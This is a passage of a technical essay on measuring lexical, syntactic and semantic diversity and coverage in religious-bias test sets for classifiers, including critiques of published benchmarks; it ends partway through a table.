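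Neither model was less biased with the original wording. Jev-1.14's intelligence ratings correlated with infant mortality at between −0.72 and −0.90 in every version. For GPT-6 Luna, the correlation ranged from −0.21 to −0.62, except in the version that combined place names with the reversed scale, where it was −0.01 and the model refused to answer 36% of the questions. The direction of the bias was fairly stable, but its measured strength for GPT-6 Luna depended heavily on the wording.

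The two 2026 studies reworded the questions around the test items, and AUGMENT used automatic rewrites, many of them faulty. The 2022 experiment therefore remains the most direct evidence on reworded test sentences, although it tested only one model, which is now outdated. The tester at the complaints desk can repeat it with little extra work, because the plain test set already has an active, a passive and a reported version of each sentence. Suppose the gap between "Christian" and "Muslim" is 0.17 in the active version and 0.24 in the passive one. With a threshold of 0.2, only the passive version fails, although both scores show bias.

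### The measures on two sentences

The simplest measures of structure use a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. For the two sentences about the coat, it might produce:

```
The   Sikh  assistant  mocked  my    coat
DET   ADJ   NOUN       VERB    POSS  NOUN

My    coat  was  mocked  by    the  Sikh  assistant
POSS  NOUN  AUX  VERB    PREP  DET  ADJ   NOUN
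```

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, look for sequences of four to eight labels that recur in a collection of texts. They call these sequences "syntactic templates", but "repeated patterns" avoids confusion with templates that have slots. The two sentences above share the sequence DET ADJ NOUN but no sequence of four labels. "The Jewish manager praised my budget" has the same sequence of labels as the first sentence, although the two share only the words "the" and "my".

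Suppose a test set consists of these three sentences, and a pattern is any sequence of four labels that occurs at least twice. The two active sentences each contain three such patterns, and the passive sentence contains none. Two of the scores that Shaib and colleagues propose are then:

$$\text{template rate} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 67\% \qquad \text{templates per word} = \frac{3 + 3 + 0}{6 + 6 + 8} = 0.30$$

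The first score is the share of sentences that contain at least one repeated pattern, and the second is the number of repeated patterns divided by the number of words. The third is the compression ratio from the previous section, calculated on the labels instead of the words. Higher values mean less variety for all three scores. As with vocabulary, the tester should calculate them on only one version of each test case.

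Text from language models tends to repeat sentence structures. When Shaib and colleagues had the model OLMo-7B summarise film reviews, about 97% of the summaries contained a repeated pattern of six part-of-speech labels. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, hardly changed this. A tester who generates sentences with a language model therefore can't rely on a higher temperature to produce new structures.

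A parser goes a step further than a tagger and groups words into phrases. In the following simplified trees, S is the sentence, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase and PP a prepositional phrase:

```
Active:   S( NP  VP( VERB  NP ) )
Passive:  S( NP  VP( AUX  VP( VERB  PP( PREP  NP ) ) ) )
```

One measure of variety is the number of distinct parse patterns, but this number depends on how much of each parse tree the tester compares. Two sentences that each consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase count as one pattern at the top level, but may count as two one level down. If the tester compares full trees, including the words, even changing "my coat" to "my new coat" creates a new pattern. The count is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states the depth of comparison.

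Tree edit distance is the smallest number of steps that turns one tree into another, where each step inserts, deletes or relabels one node. Turning the active tree above into the passive one takes four insertions: AUX, the second VP, PP and PREP. If the trees also include the part of speech of every word inside the noun phrases, the distance rises to eight, because "the Sikh assistant" and "my coat" have swapped places. *A Quality-based Syntactic Template Retriever for Syntactically-controlled Paraphrase Generation* (2023) uses this distance to check how closely a paraphrase follows a required structure.

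A tester can score a whole test set by averaging the distance over all pairs of sentences. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) introduced a version of this for dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, and *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) also uses it. The method labels each word with its part of speech, then adds the labels of the words linked to it. Two trees count as similar if many of these combined labels match. After linked words' labels are added once, four of the six words in the active sentence ("the", "Sikh", "my" and "coat") have an exact match in the passive one, so the two sentences score as fairly similar, although they share no sequence of four parts of speech.

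Like vocabulary scores, all these measures describe diversity, not coverage. The ten refund stories probably have ten different sentence patterns, so they would score higher than the 30 plain sentences, which have three, even though the stories contain no passive sentences.

A tester can get closer to measuring coverage by tagging a year of customers' messages, listing the 100 most common patterns and counting how many of them occur in the test set. Shaib and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that about three quarters of OLMo's patterns were among the 50,000 most common six-label patterns in a sample of its training data. The tester's list would still leave out structures that customers seldom use.

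### Sentence length and parser errors

Longer sentences have more places where a pattern can repeat. A sentence of n words contains n − 3 sequences of four labels, so a typical sentence from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, with 7 words, has 4, and a typical BTC-SAM sentence, with 22 words, has 19. BTC-SAM would therefore have a higher template rate even if both sets were equally repetitive.

Shaib and colleagues divide by the number of words for this reason, and *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that longer texts tend to contain more templates. But the division doesn't fully solve the problem for short sentences. If every sequence in both sets were a repeated pattern, the score would be 4/7, or 0.57, for the shorter sentences and 19/22, or 0.86, for the longer ones.

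Length affects the other measures as well. Every additional phrase adds at least one step to the edit distance, so a rewrite that only adds a clause can seem to have a very different structure. Cutting texts to equal length, as researchers do when measuring vocabulary, works badly here because a shortened sentence has a different structure from the original. It is better to compare only sentences of similar length, such as 10 to 15 words, and to draw the same number from each test set.

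Taggers and parsers also make mistakes. "Christian" is a first name as well as a religious identity term, so a tagger may label it as a proper noun but label "Jewish" as an adjective. Two versions of one test case would then have different patterns even though they have the same structure. Such errors often produce unusual patterns, which makes a test set look more varied than it is. They are probably more common in real complaints than in edited text, because complaints have missing commas and misspelt words.

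The tester can use valid test cases to estimate how often the tagger makes mistakes. If the versions of a test case differ only in one identity term, they should all get the same pattern, so any disagreement points to an error. If the versions disagree in 12 of 100 test cases, the tagger has made a mistake in at least 12 cases. The true number may be higher, because a tagger can make the same mistake in every version.

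### BTC-SAM's structural scores

BTC-SAM has a separate step for varying sentence structure, and some of the rewritten sentences exposed biases that the originals had not. To show that this step makes the sentences more varied, Kardkovács and colleagues report two scores, "GF-score" and "S-unique". They describe S-unique as a measure of unique syntax patterns.

| Step | Sentences | GF-score | S-unique |
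|---|---|---|---|
| First sentences | 3,657 | 114.86 | 20.41 |
| Different wording | 14,325 | 121.89 | 21.19 |
| Different sentence structure | 3,481 | 165.16 | 28.19 |
| Additional ideas | 2,119 | 125.49 | 20.97 |
| Overall | 23,562 | 125.81 | 21.97 |

The columns almost certainly contain sentence lengths under the wrong headings. Their overall values, 125.81 and 21.97, are almost the same as the average sentence length that the paper gives elsewhere, 127.5 characters and 22.08 words. Averaging the four steps, weighted by their number of sentences, gives exactly 127.5 and 22.08. The paper presents the high value of 28.19 as evidence of new structures, but this value is almost certainly a sentence length too.

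The structural step would then have the highest values simply because its sentences are the longest. In that step, the language model is prompted to "rephrase and extend" each sentence by adding context. These scores are not evidence about syntax until someone has checked the published version for a correction and recalculated them from the sentences that Kardkovács and colleagues released.

The paper's more useful structural figures are edit distances, which Kardkovács and colleagues used to measure how far the rewrites were from the first sentences. They took the measure from a 2019 paper on paraphrasing. The mean distance was 4.80 for the structural rewrites and 2.50 for the rewordings, so the structural prompt changed the sentences more.

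It is harder to say how large a change 4.80 is. If the two mislabelled columns are lengths, the structural rewrites are on average about 7.8 words longer than the first sentences. In a tree with a node for every word, those extra words would require at least 7.8 insertions, more than the reported distance. In that case, the trees must have been less detailed or the calculation different. With trees like the simplified ones above, 4.80 would be slightly more than one switch from active to passive.

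Some of that distance also comes from added content. The structural rewrite of the sentence about the Asian engineer's award is passive and ends with "showcasing his exceptional skills in the field". If a classifier treats the groups differently only in the rewrite, the cause could be the passive voice or the extra praise. The tester can find out which by running the passive sentence without the added phrase.

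### Dialect and register

Customers write in different kinds of English. One might write "I wish to complain about the conduct of your assistant", and another "Your assistant was dead rude". These sentences differ in register, or level of formality. Dialects also differ in grammar. In African American English, a speaker can leave out "are", as in "They walking too fast", or use "be" for something habitual, as in "I be at the office".

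At the complaints desk, dialect usually marks the customer writing the message, not the assistant mentioned in it. A tester can write all four religious versions of a sentence in one dialect to check whether religious bias appears in that dialect, which makes dialect one more factor in the domain. If the tester compares the same complaint in two dialects, dialect marks the group, and the test concerns a different type of bias.

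AUGMENT is one of the few tools that produce such variants on purpose. When Chataigner and colleagues let language models paraphrase freely, most of the results were formal rewrites or used synonyms, and fewer changed the voice or dialect. Asking only for paraphrases is thus unlikely to cover these kinds of variation.

Targeted rewrites need careful checking. AUGMENT's filter checks whether a rewrite makes the requested kind of change, keeps the meaning and sounds natural. Chataigner and colleagues compared the filter's decisions with human judgements of 4,452 rewrites. In the table, precision is the share of accepted rewrites that people judged valid, and recall is the share of rewrites judged valid by people that the filter accepted.

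| Kind of rewrite | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| Prepositions | 88.7% | 90.7% |
| African American English | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Synonyms | 66.6% | 90.6% |
| Active or passive voice | 42.6% | 72.4% |

More than half of the voice changes that passed the filter were invalid. Before filtering, about 33% of the voice changes from ChatGPT and 39% of those from DeepSeek were valid, so the filter was only slightly better than accepting everything. It may do worse on new sentences, because the team chose its thresholds to fit these same judgements. The high share of invalid rewrites also casts doubt on the large effects of voice changes on Gemma 3 12B, since many of the rewrites probably changed more than the voice.

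The language models often rearranged a sentence without changing its voice, replaced words with synonyms, or left out part of the content. A program can recognise a passive sentence fairly reliably, but it is less reliable at detecting new words when the word order has changed. Even the human judges often disagreed about voice changes. Some sentences, such as "The assistant laughed", have no passive version. The ten passive sentences in the plain test set are easier to write by hand.

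The figures for African American English look better but rest on weaker judgements. None of the three annotators had formal expertise in the dialect, and two were not native speakers of English. The filter also checks for naturalness by rejecting any rewrite that GPT-Neo, an older language model, scores as more than 2.5 times as surprising as the original. This check made the filter less accurate for African American English, and Chataigner and colleagues suspect that GPT-Neo is biased against the dialect. If so, the filter can remove valid dialect sentences because of the same kind of bias that the fairness test is meant to detect.

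Speakers of a dialect are better able to write or check test sentences in it. They can also tell the tester which dialects to include, since a retailer in Glasgow or Birmingham may need to test Scots or Indian English more than African American English.

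## Measuring variety of meaning and activity inside the model

"The assistant laughed at my turban" and "A man on the till found my headwear hilarious" mean almost the same thing, but they share only the words "the" and "my" and have different parse trees. The pair would therefore score as varied on measures of vocabulary and structure. Testers use sentence embeddings to compare meanings.

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from a sentence. The small model MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, turns every sentence into 384 numbers. Its developers trained it to produce similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

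$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The two-number lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. Identical lists have a similarity of 1, and lists for unrelated sentences should have a similarity close to 0. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance.

### Average distance and the Vendi score

The most common embedding-based score is the average distance between all pairs of sentences. Suppose a test set has three sentences, about a coat, a scarf and a budget. The coat and scarf sentences have a similarity of 0.8, and the budget sentence has a similarity of 0 to both. The distances are 0.2, 1 and 1, so the average is 0.73.

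This average barely changes once a set is fairly varied. If 20 sentences consist of ten identical pairs, and the pairs have nothing in common, the average distance is 0.95. If all 20 sentences are completely different, it is 1, although the set now contains twice as many distinct sentences. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a score that would double in this case, from 10 to 20:

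$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Here n is the number of sentences, and the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by n. They add up to 1 and show how the content of the set divides into independent parts. For the three sentences above:

$$\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = 0.60,\ 0.33,\ 0.07$$

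The budget sentence accounts for 0.33. The coat and scarf sentences account for 0.60 through what they share and 0.07 through how they differ. The score is about 2.35, so the three sentences are as varied as 2.35 completely different ones. Scores range from 1, for identical sentences, to n, for n completely different ones.

The score needs no reference set, which Friedman and Dieng consider an advantage, but this also means that it measures diversity rather than coverage. A sentence about volcanoes would probably raise the score more than one about turbans, even though volcanoes are irrelevant to customers' complaints to a shop. The score can also fall when the test set grows. A set with one coat sentence and one completely different turban sentence scores 2. Adding 18 copies of the coat sentence lowers the score to 1.22, although the set still covers both garments.

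Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 such measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built series of text collections, each with 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, and varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how unrelated the topics were. A good measure should rank the collections from least to most diverse. Average distance did so poorly that Su and colleagues advise against using it. The Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the correct order. The best measure was graph entropy, which uses a network of links between the sentences and reached 0.88.

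The results depended partly on the embedding model. Average distance detected both the number of topics and their balance poorly with MiniLM, but reasonably well with Qwen3, a newer model. The ranking may also not hold for fairness tests, whose sentences are much more alike than sentences from 50 Wikipedia topics.

### Where an embedding places each group

"The Muslim assistant mocked my coat" and "The Sikh assistant mocked my coat" differ by one word. Suppose their embeddings have a similarity of 0.95, while replacing "coat" with "budget" in one of them lowers the similarity to 0.75. A diversity score based on these embeddings would be almost as high for a test set that mentions only Muslims as for one that alternates between Muslims and Sikhs, even if the classifier treats the two groups very differently.

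An embedding can also place the two versions far apart for reasons unrelated to the complaint. If the Sikh version says "the Sikh bloke on the till", some of the distance comes from the informal wording. Embedding models learn from ordinary text, where "Sikh" often appears near "Punjab" and "turban", so the sentence about the coat may end up close to sentences about India. The embedding model may also have learned the same prejudices the tester is looking for in the classifier.

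The choice of embedding model determines which differences the measures can detect. When Su and colleagues used an embedding model for writing style, none of the measures captured diversity of topic. They recommend checking that an embedding reflects the kind of difference that matters. At the complaints desk, the tester can take ten valid test cases and compare the distances between religious versions with the distances between topics. If the religious versions are almost identical in the embedding, one version of each test case is enough here too, and the tester can count the groups from the written list.

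### Clusters of real messages

Embeddings come closest to measuring coverage when the tester compares the test set with real inputs. The tester embeds a year of customers' messages, and a clustering program groups those that lie close together. Then:

$$\text{cluster coverage} = \frac{\text{clusters that contain at least one test sentence}}{\text{all clusters}}$$

Unlike the Vendi score, this figure has a denominator that represents what customers write about. The tester can also read the messages in a cluster that has no test sentences and write a test case for it.

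Suppose 40,000 messages form 50 clusters, such as late deliveries, refunds and rude staff. The ten refund stories all fall into one cluster, so they cover 2% of the clusters. The 30 plain sentences cover all 120 combinations on the tester's list. But they are all about an assistant who mocks or praises something, so they might reach only two clusters, or 4%. Some of the other 48 clusters may be irrelevant to a test about assistants, but a cluster about home deliveries might show that the list should include drivers.

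Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Averages*, applied this idea to three benchmarks for search systems. They used a language model to pick out the people, concepts and methods in each document, clustered these, and counted the clusters with at least one test query. They also calculated a stricter figure, the share of documents in clusters with at least five queries.

| Benchmark | Test queries | Clusters with a query | Documents in clusters with five or more |
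|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 323 | 50.9% | 11% |
| FiQA (finance) | 648 | 60.9% | 38% |
| SciDocs (science) | 1,000 | 89.2% | 48% |

Most of the gaps in the medical benchmark concerned research methods, such as clinical trials and surveys. When Klearman and colleagues generated new query sets for the empty clusters, the share of clusters with a query rose to between 90.3% and 100%.

Their clusters represent the documents in a collection, not what users search for. A fairness tester needs inputs from real users, because test authors and users can have different interests. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate change benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while people who ask language models about the topic want broader, more practical knowledge.

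Cluster coverage also depends on the number of clusters. With a single cluster, any test set has 100% coverage. *Predictive Authoring for Brazilian Portuguese Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2023), a study of communication aids, measured the share of clusters of human-written sentences that a generated collection covered. That share fell as the number of clusters rose from 10 to 200. Testers should therefore report coverage for several numbers of clusters.

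Measured coverage also depends on the rule for assigning sentences to clusters. Klearman and colleagues give the number of medical clusters without a query as 182 in one place and 42 in another, which would mean a coverage of 50.9% or 88.7%. The numbers may differ because they assigned queries to clusters sometimes by the query's own content and sometimes by the documents that answer it. Many clustering programs assign every sentence to the nearest cluster, however far away it is, so the tester should set a maximum distance.

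A more serious problem for fairness testing is that rare groups may not form a cluster at all. If only two messages a year mention a Sikh person, they will end up in clusters about coats or refunds. Clusters can supply the situations, but the groups still have to come from the written list. *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a method that could supply the situations. It clusters a model's real input texts by topic and uses a language model to write tests for the different topics. The tester could then write each test for all four religious groups. With one test case per cluster, the tester would have 50 test cases and 200 sentences.

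### GenFair's diversity scores

*GenFair*, the test generator from 2025, is one of the few fairness tools with a published score for variety of meaning. It starts from 15 templates with slots for three attributes, such as religion, occupation and income, and fills them to make 3,000 sentences. It then varies these sentences in three steps:

1. It replaces attributes with values from other classes, such as "Hispanic" with "Asian".
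2. It strengthens, negates or swaps an attribute, for example by changing "financial hardship" to "severe financial hardship".
3. It moves attributes to extremes, for example from "senior" to "beginner" or from no children to many.

This produced 37,000 sentences, and the experiment used the first 7,000. The comparison included 7,000 sentences from ordinary templates and 7,000 from a version of ASTRAEA, the grammar-based generator.

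| Method | Syntactic diversity | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| GenFair | 10.06 | 76.68 |
| Templates | 9.56 | 60.73 |
| ASTRAEA (rebuilt) | 5.31 | 24.81 |

It is unclear what these numbers mean, because the paper gives no formula or scale for either score. It mentions only unique parse trees and varied words for the syntactic score, and embeddings, cosine similarity and WordNet for the semantic score. A cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so 76.68 is not a plain average distance. If it is an average distance multiplied by 100, the average similarity would be only 0.23, which seems too low for sentences from 15 templates. The scores may also be averages per sentence, as the heading of the results table suggests, which could favor longer sentences.

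The comparison with ASTRAEA is also weak because GenFair rebuilt the method with a single sentence pattern, roughly "The [person], who is a [occupation] from a [income group], feels happy", with five possible verbs and six possible endings. Measured with GPT-2, an older language model, the resulting sentences were about 23 times as surprising as GenFair's, whereas the original ASTRAEA sentences were mostly well formed. The low scores therefore reflect the rebuilt grammar more than grammar-based testing in general.

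The comparison with templates is more informative. GenFair's syntactic score is only 5% higher, probably because its three steps mainly change attributes and leave sentence structure unchanged. Its semantic score is 26% higher, but changing "financial hardship" to "severe financial hardship" can raise that score without adding a new situation or stereotype. Using the first 7,000 sentences may also have reduced the variety, if the program produced all the variants of one sentence before moving on to the next.

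GenFair also had the highest detection rate on GPT-4, at 73% compared with 39% for the rebuilt ASTRAEA. However, not all of the comparisons behind these rates are valid test cases. In one example, a male nurse "is recognized" for his patient care and a female nurse "is not recognized" for hers. A difference in the tone of the model's replies would not be a sign of bias, because the two sentences differ in more than gender.

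### Counting active neurons

Embeddings describe the test sentences, usually with a different model from the one under test. Neuron coverage describes how the classifier itself responds to them. In its simplest form, it is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test sentence:

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons with a highest output above } t}{\text{all neurons}}$$

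Suppose a tiny classifier has four neurons, whose highest outputs over the whole test set are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Neuron coverage is 100% with a threshold of 0.25, 75% with 0.5 and 50% with 0.75. The threshold also affects coverage in real models. In their 2026 study of neuron coverage, Ren and colleagues ran 5,000 texts through BERT, a language model from 2018. With a threshold of 0.25, the texts activated every neuron, so no further test could raise coverage. With a threshold of 0.75, coverage was 83%.

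Ren and colleagues tested this measure and six others. Some of these measure how much of each neuron's usual range the tests reach or count how many neurons go beyond it, and some measure how neurons vary together. Combining the seven measures with different thresholds and three models (BERT, T5 and Llama 2) gave 33 configurations for classification tasks.

One test of whether coverage reflects the spread of inputs compared 5,000 different texts with two repetitive sets, made by repeatedly altering a small sample of those texts slightly. One repetitive set was the same size as the original and the other was larger. Coverage should be highest for the original texts and lowest for the smaller repetitive set, and this order held in 26 of the 33 configurations. Most of the exceptions involved low thresholds or the measures of how neurons vary together.

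Another experiment tested "sample fairness", the paper's term for having a balanced number of texts from each class, such as positive and negative reviews, in a test set. In 30 of 33 configurations, coverage was higher for 5,000 texts from two classes than for 5,000 from one class, and lowest for 2,500 from one class. The term has nothing to do with social groups, so at the complaints desk, a set with equal numbers of positive and negative messages would be "fair" even if none mentioned a Sikh person.

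Coverage was much worse at recognising inputs that cause errors. Ren and colleagues made small changes to texts, such as misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne", and separated the changes that caused errors from those that did not. The error-causing changes added only the extra 0.32% of coverage mentioned in the first section (0.28% elsewhere in the paper). Using coverage to guide the search for these texts helped a little more. When the program kept changes that raised any of three coverage measures, 20.45% of the new texts caused errors, compared with 15.89% for random changes.

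For bias tests, these results suggest that testers can use neuron coverage to detect when a set is repetitive or lacks one of the classes. A rarefied word count or a table of topics can reveal similar problems with less work and without access to the inside of the classifier. The results do not show that higher coverage makes finding bias more likely, because none of the experiments compared social groups. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes the link between higher coverage and more errors as an assumption behind the whole approach, and lists the relation between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

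Neuron coverage may also fail to detect that a group is missing. Ren and colleagues average each neuron's output over all the words in a text, so changing "Muslim" to "Sikh" may have little effect on the result. The tester can check this by removing all the Sikh versions from the test set and calculating coverage again. If coverage hardly changes, the tester can't use it to decide whether the set includes enough sentences about Sikhs.

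Shortening a fairness test by neuron coverage is risky until someone has made that check. In *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (2022), removing test sentences that added no coverage shortened the test sets by 71% on average. If the Sikh version of a sentence activates the same neurons as the Muslim version, this kind of filter would delete the Sikh version, and the test could no longer compare the two as intended.

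### Counting concepts instead of neurons

A single neuron usually has no clear meaning, so a list of inactive neurons doesn't show a tester what to write next. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, address this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Ideally, each feature responds to one concept, and a program gives it a label in words. The coverage of a concept c in a benchmark is then:

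$$\text{coverage}(c) = \frac{\text{total activity of } c}{\text{average total activity of all concepts}}$$

A value of 1 means that the benchmark activates the concept as strongly as it activates the average concept. Bohacek and colleagues applied this measure to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks, including the bias tests BBQ and CrowS-Pairs. They found that 314 concepts, about 1%, were missing from all ten. Many of these concerned law or an AI system's own instructions. One of the best-covered concepts was English Premier League football.

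Most gaps of this kind are irrelevant to a particular test. A language model judged between 4.9% and 34.5% of the concepts for Llama to be relevant, depending on the benchmark. The tester at the complaints desk would therefore have to pick out the concepts that matter for religious bias, again by writing a list. The method also cannot detect gaps for concepts that the autoencoder doesn't represent. If the autoencoder has a feature for turbans but none for the kara, a steel bracelet that many Sikhs wear, the method won't detect that a test set omits the kara.

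## Checking that higher coverage finds more bias

Every measure in the previous sections depends on the assumption that a test set with a higher score finds more of a classifier's biases. An experiment can check this if it compares sets of equal size, counts distinct biases instead of failures, uses several classifiers, and repeats the runs to separate bias from noise.

### Designing the experiment

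Suppose the tester at the complaints desk has a pool of 360 valid test cases, one for each combination of concept term, sentence form, sentiment and role. They draw 60 random sets of 30 cases, calculate the pairwise coverage of each set, run all the sets on several classifiers, and count the distinct biases each set finds. They calculate Spearman's rank correlation between coverage and the number of biases found, which is 1 if the sets rank in the same order on both measures and close to 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. With 60 sets, a correlation below about 0.25 could easily be due to chance.

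The sets need to be the same size because a larger set usually has both higher coverage and more failures. In *BiasFinder*, Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues (2021) show how much size can matter. Their tool turns real film reviews and tweets into templates by finding the words that reveal a person's gender. They ran its sentences and those of the Equity Evaluation Corpus on five classifiers trained on film reviews and five trained on tweets, then counted the pairs in which the male and female versions got different labels.

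| Classifiers trained on | Test set | Sentences | Failing pairs, all five classifiers | Failing pairs per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BiasFinder | 153,866 | 42,349 | 28 |
| Film reviews | Equity Evaluation Corpus | 8,400 | 22,942 | 273 |
| Tweets | BiasFinder | 63,104 | 124,417 | 197 |
| Tweets | Equity Evaluation Corpus | 8,400 | 2,110 | 25 |

Asyrofi and colleagues compared raw counts of failing pairs, and BiasFinder had the higher count on all ten classifiers. Per sentence, the Equity Evaluation Corpus found about ten times as many failing pairs as BiasFinder on the classifiers trained on film reviews, while BiasFinder found about eight times as many as the corpus on those trained on tweets.

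One situation can produce many failing pairs, so even the figures per sentence don't measure how many biases were found. Each situation in the Equity Evaluation Corpus has 30 male and 30 female versions, which make 900 pairs. If a classifier labels all the male versions positive and all the female versions negative, all 900 pairs fail. The 2,110 pairs in the last row could therefore come from as few as three situations.

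To group failures by cause, the tester can change one feature of a failing test case at a time. Suppose the classifier scores "The Sikh assistant mocked my coat" differently from the same sentence with "Christian", and the difference disappears when "budget" replaces "coat". The cause is probably the mention of clothing. Ten failures that all disappear when the tester replaces the clothing word count as one bias.

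How to repeat the runs depends on the classifier. An ordinary sentiment classifier always gives a sentence the same score, but a copy trained from different random starting values would score it slightly differently, so the tester should train several copies if possible. A general language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester should also send identical prompts twice and count how often the two answers differ enough to "fail".

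### Evidence from image classifiers

The closest match to this design is an older experiment on images. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, drew 60 random sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and tested six networks that recognise digits, clothes and other objects. They clustered similar misclassified images and counted each cluster as one fault. For one of the digit networks, this reduced more than 9,000 errors to 85 faults.

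They also checked whether the groups corresponded to separate causes. They retrained two of the networks on 85% of the images in one group. The retrained networks classified 67% and 69% of the remaining 15% correctly, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. The tester at the complaints desk could do the same by retraining the classifier on some of the failures about dress and checking whether the failures about worship disappear too.

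The best measure in the experiment was geometric diversity:

$$G = \det(V V^{T})$$

V is a table with one row of features for each image. For two images with the features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), G is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. G would be 0 if the images were identical, and 1 if their feature vectors were perpendicular and still had length 1.

On four of the networks, the correlation between geometric diversity and the number of faults ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. The relationship is real but weak, since even 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the sets' ranks. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted errors without grouping them, they found no significant correlation.

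Most correlations between neuron coverage and faults were not significant, and some were contradictory. On one digit network, one neuron coverage measure had a correlation with faults of −0.28 for sets of 100 images and +0.27 for sets of 200. Each result would count as statistically significant by itself, so a researcher who tried only one size could have drawn a confident but wrong conclusion.

### New failures from BTC-SAM's rewrites

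For text, the most relevant figures come from BTC-SAM. Kardkovács and colleagues ran its test cases on 14 sentiment classifiers and counted the rewrites that failed when the original sentence had passed. The last column below shows their averages divided by the number of test cases in each step.

| Step | Test cases | New failures per classifier | New failures per 100 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
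| First sentences | 928 | 117.57 | 12.7 |
| Different wording | 3,575 | 50.64 | 1.4 |
| Different sentence structure | 873 | 7.86 | 0.9 |

(The paper gives 13.34% for the first sentences, which would correspond to 881 test cases instead of 928.)

Kardkovács and colleagues conclude that all aspects of linguistic diversity are relevant in bias testing. The experiment shows that rewrites can expose failures that the original sentences missed. But it did not include an equal number of new sentences of the original kind, so it doesn't show that rewriting is a better use of extra test cases than writing more of those sentences. If another 873 of them had failed at the same rate as the first 928, they would have produced about 111 failures, 14 times as many as the structural rewrites.

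That estimate overstates how much new bias the extra sentences would find, because many of their failures would repeat biases already found with the first 928. The count for the rewrites excludes such repeats when the original sentence failed. A fair comparison would add 873 test cases of each kind and count the new causes of failure.

Some of the new failures may also be noise, because a rewrite can push a gap between groups from just below the threshold to just above it. Each original has about four rewrites, and each is another chance to cross the threshold. The tester can check for this by counting the originals that fail but have rewrites that pass. If failures disappear about as often as they appear, rewriting may mostly be moving borderline cases across the threshold in both directions. Kardkovács and colleagues do not report this count.

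Other new failures come from a change of meaning. In one example, some classifiers passed on a sentence about someone "extremely competitive" but failed on a version in which the person "wasn't competitive at all". BTC-SAM counts this as different wording, although the new sentence describes the opposite trait. The failure is therefore better evidence for covering more traits than for using a richer vocabulary.

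### Detection rates for CrowS-Pairs and BTC-SAM

CrowS-Pairs has about half as many distinct words as BTC-SAM with GPT, but its published detection rate is higher for five of the seven types of bias. The table also shows the average of the paper's results for CrowS-Pairs on each of the 14 classifiers, which should match the published rate.

| Type of bias | CrowS-Pairs, published | CrowS-Pairs, recalculated | BTC-SAM, published | Comparisons in each BTC-SAM test case |
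|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 13.1% | 13.2% | 11.0% | 3 |
| Disability | 31.4% | 32.0% | 20.5% | 6 |
| Gender | 13.4% | 13.8% | 5.8% | 1 |
| Nationality | 11.2% | 11.9% | 14.4% | 10 |
| Race | 12.9% | 13.2% | 11.2% | 10 |
| Religion | 12.2% | 15.4% | 17.0% | 6 |
| Sexual orientation | 20.0% | 17.6% | 17.2% | 6 |

The recalculation reduces BTC-SAM's lead on religion to 1.6 percentage points, equivalent to fewer than two of the 105 religion pairs in CrowS-Pairs. BTC-SAM's separate results match its published rates except for gender and race. They include no row for race, and the row for gender averages 11.2%, the published rate for race. The two may be mixed up in the paper, but CrowS-Pairs has a higher rate for gender than BTC-SAM either way.

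These rates don't show which test set covers more. A high rate can come from detecting the same few biases many times, as with the ten garments in the first section. The CrowS-Pairs writers probably chose many famous stereotypes, which could have this effect, and some of the failures may come from faulty pairs. But BTC-SAM compares up to five groups in one test case, which gives each case more chances to fail.

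The results also depend heavily on the classifier, and a test set that detects more bias than another on one classifier can detect less on a different one. On a classifier for financial tweets, the religion pairs in CrowS-Pairs had a detection rate of 37.1%, compared with 6.3% for BTC-SAM. On a classifier for general tweets, the rate was 7.6% for CrowS-Pairs and 26.4% for BTC-SAM.

*Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased* (2025) argues that the absolute score from a bias test matters less than how the test ranks models. CrowS-Pairs and BTC-SAM also rank the two classifiers in opposite orders on religion.

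### Changing the test and the definition of failure together

Parziale and colleagues compared their test generator, CAFFE, with METAL, an earlier tool that also changes the input and checks whether the output stays consistent. They ran the comparison on the model Llama 2, using three tasks.

| Task | Failure rate with METAL | Failure rate with CAFFE |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic text | about 0.32 | 0.938 |
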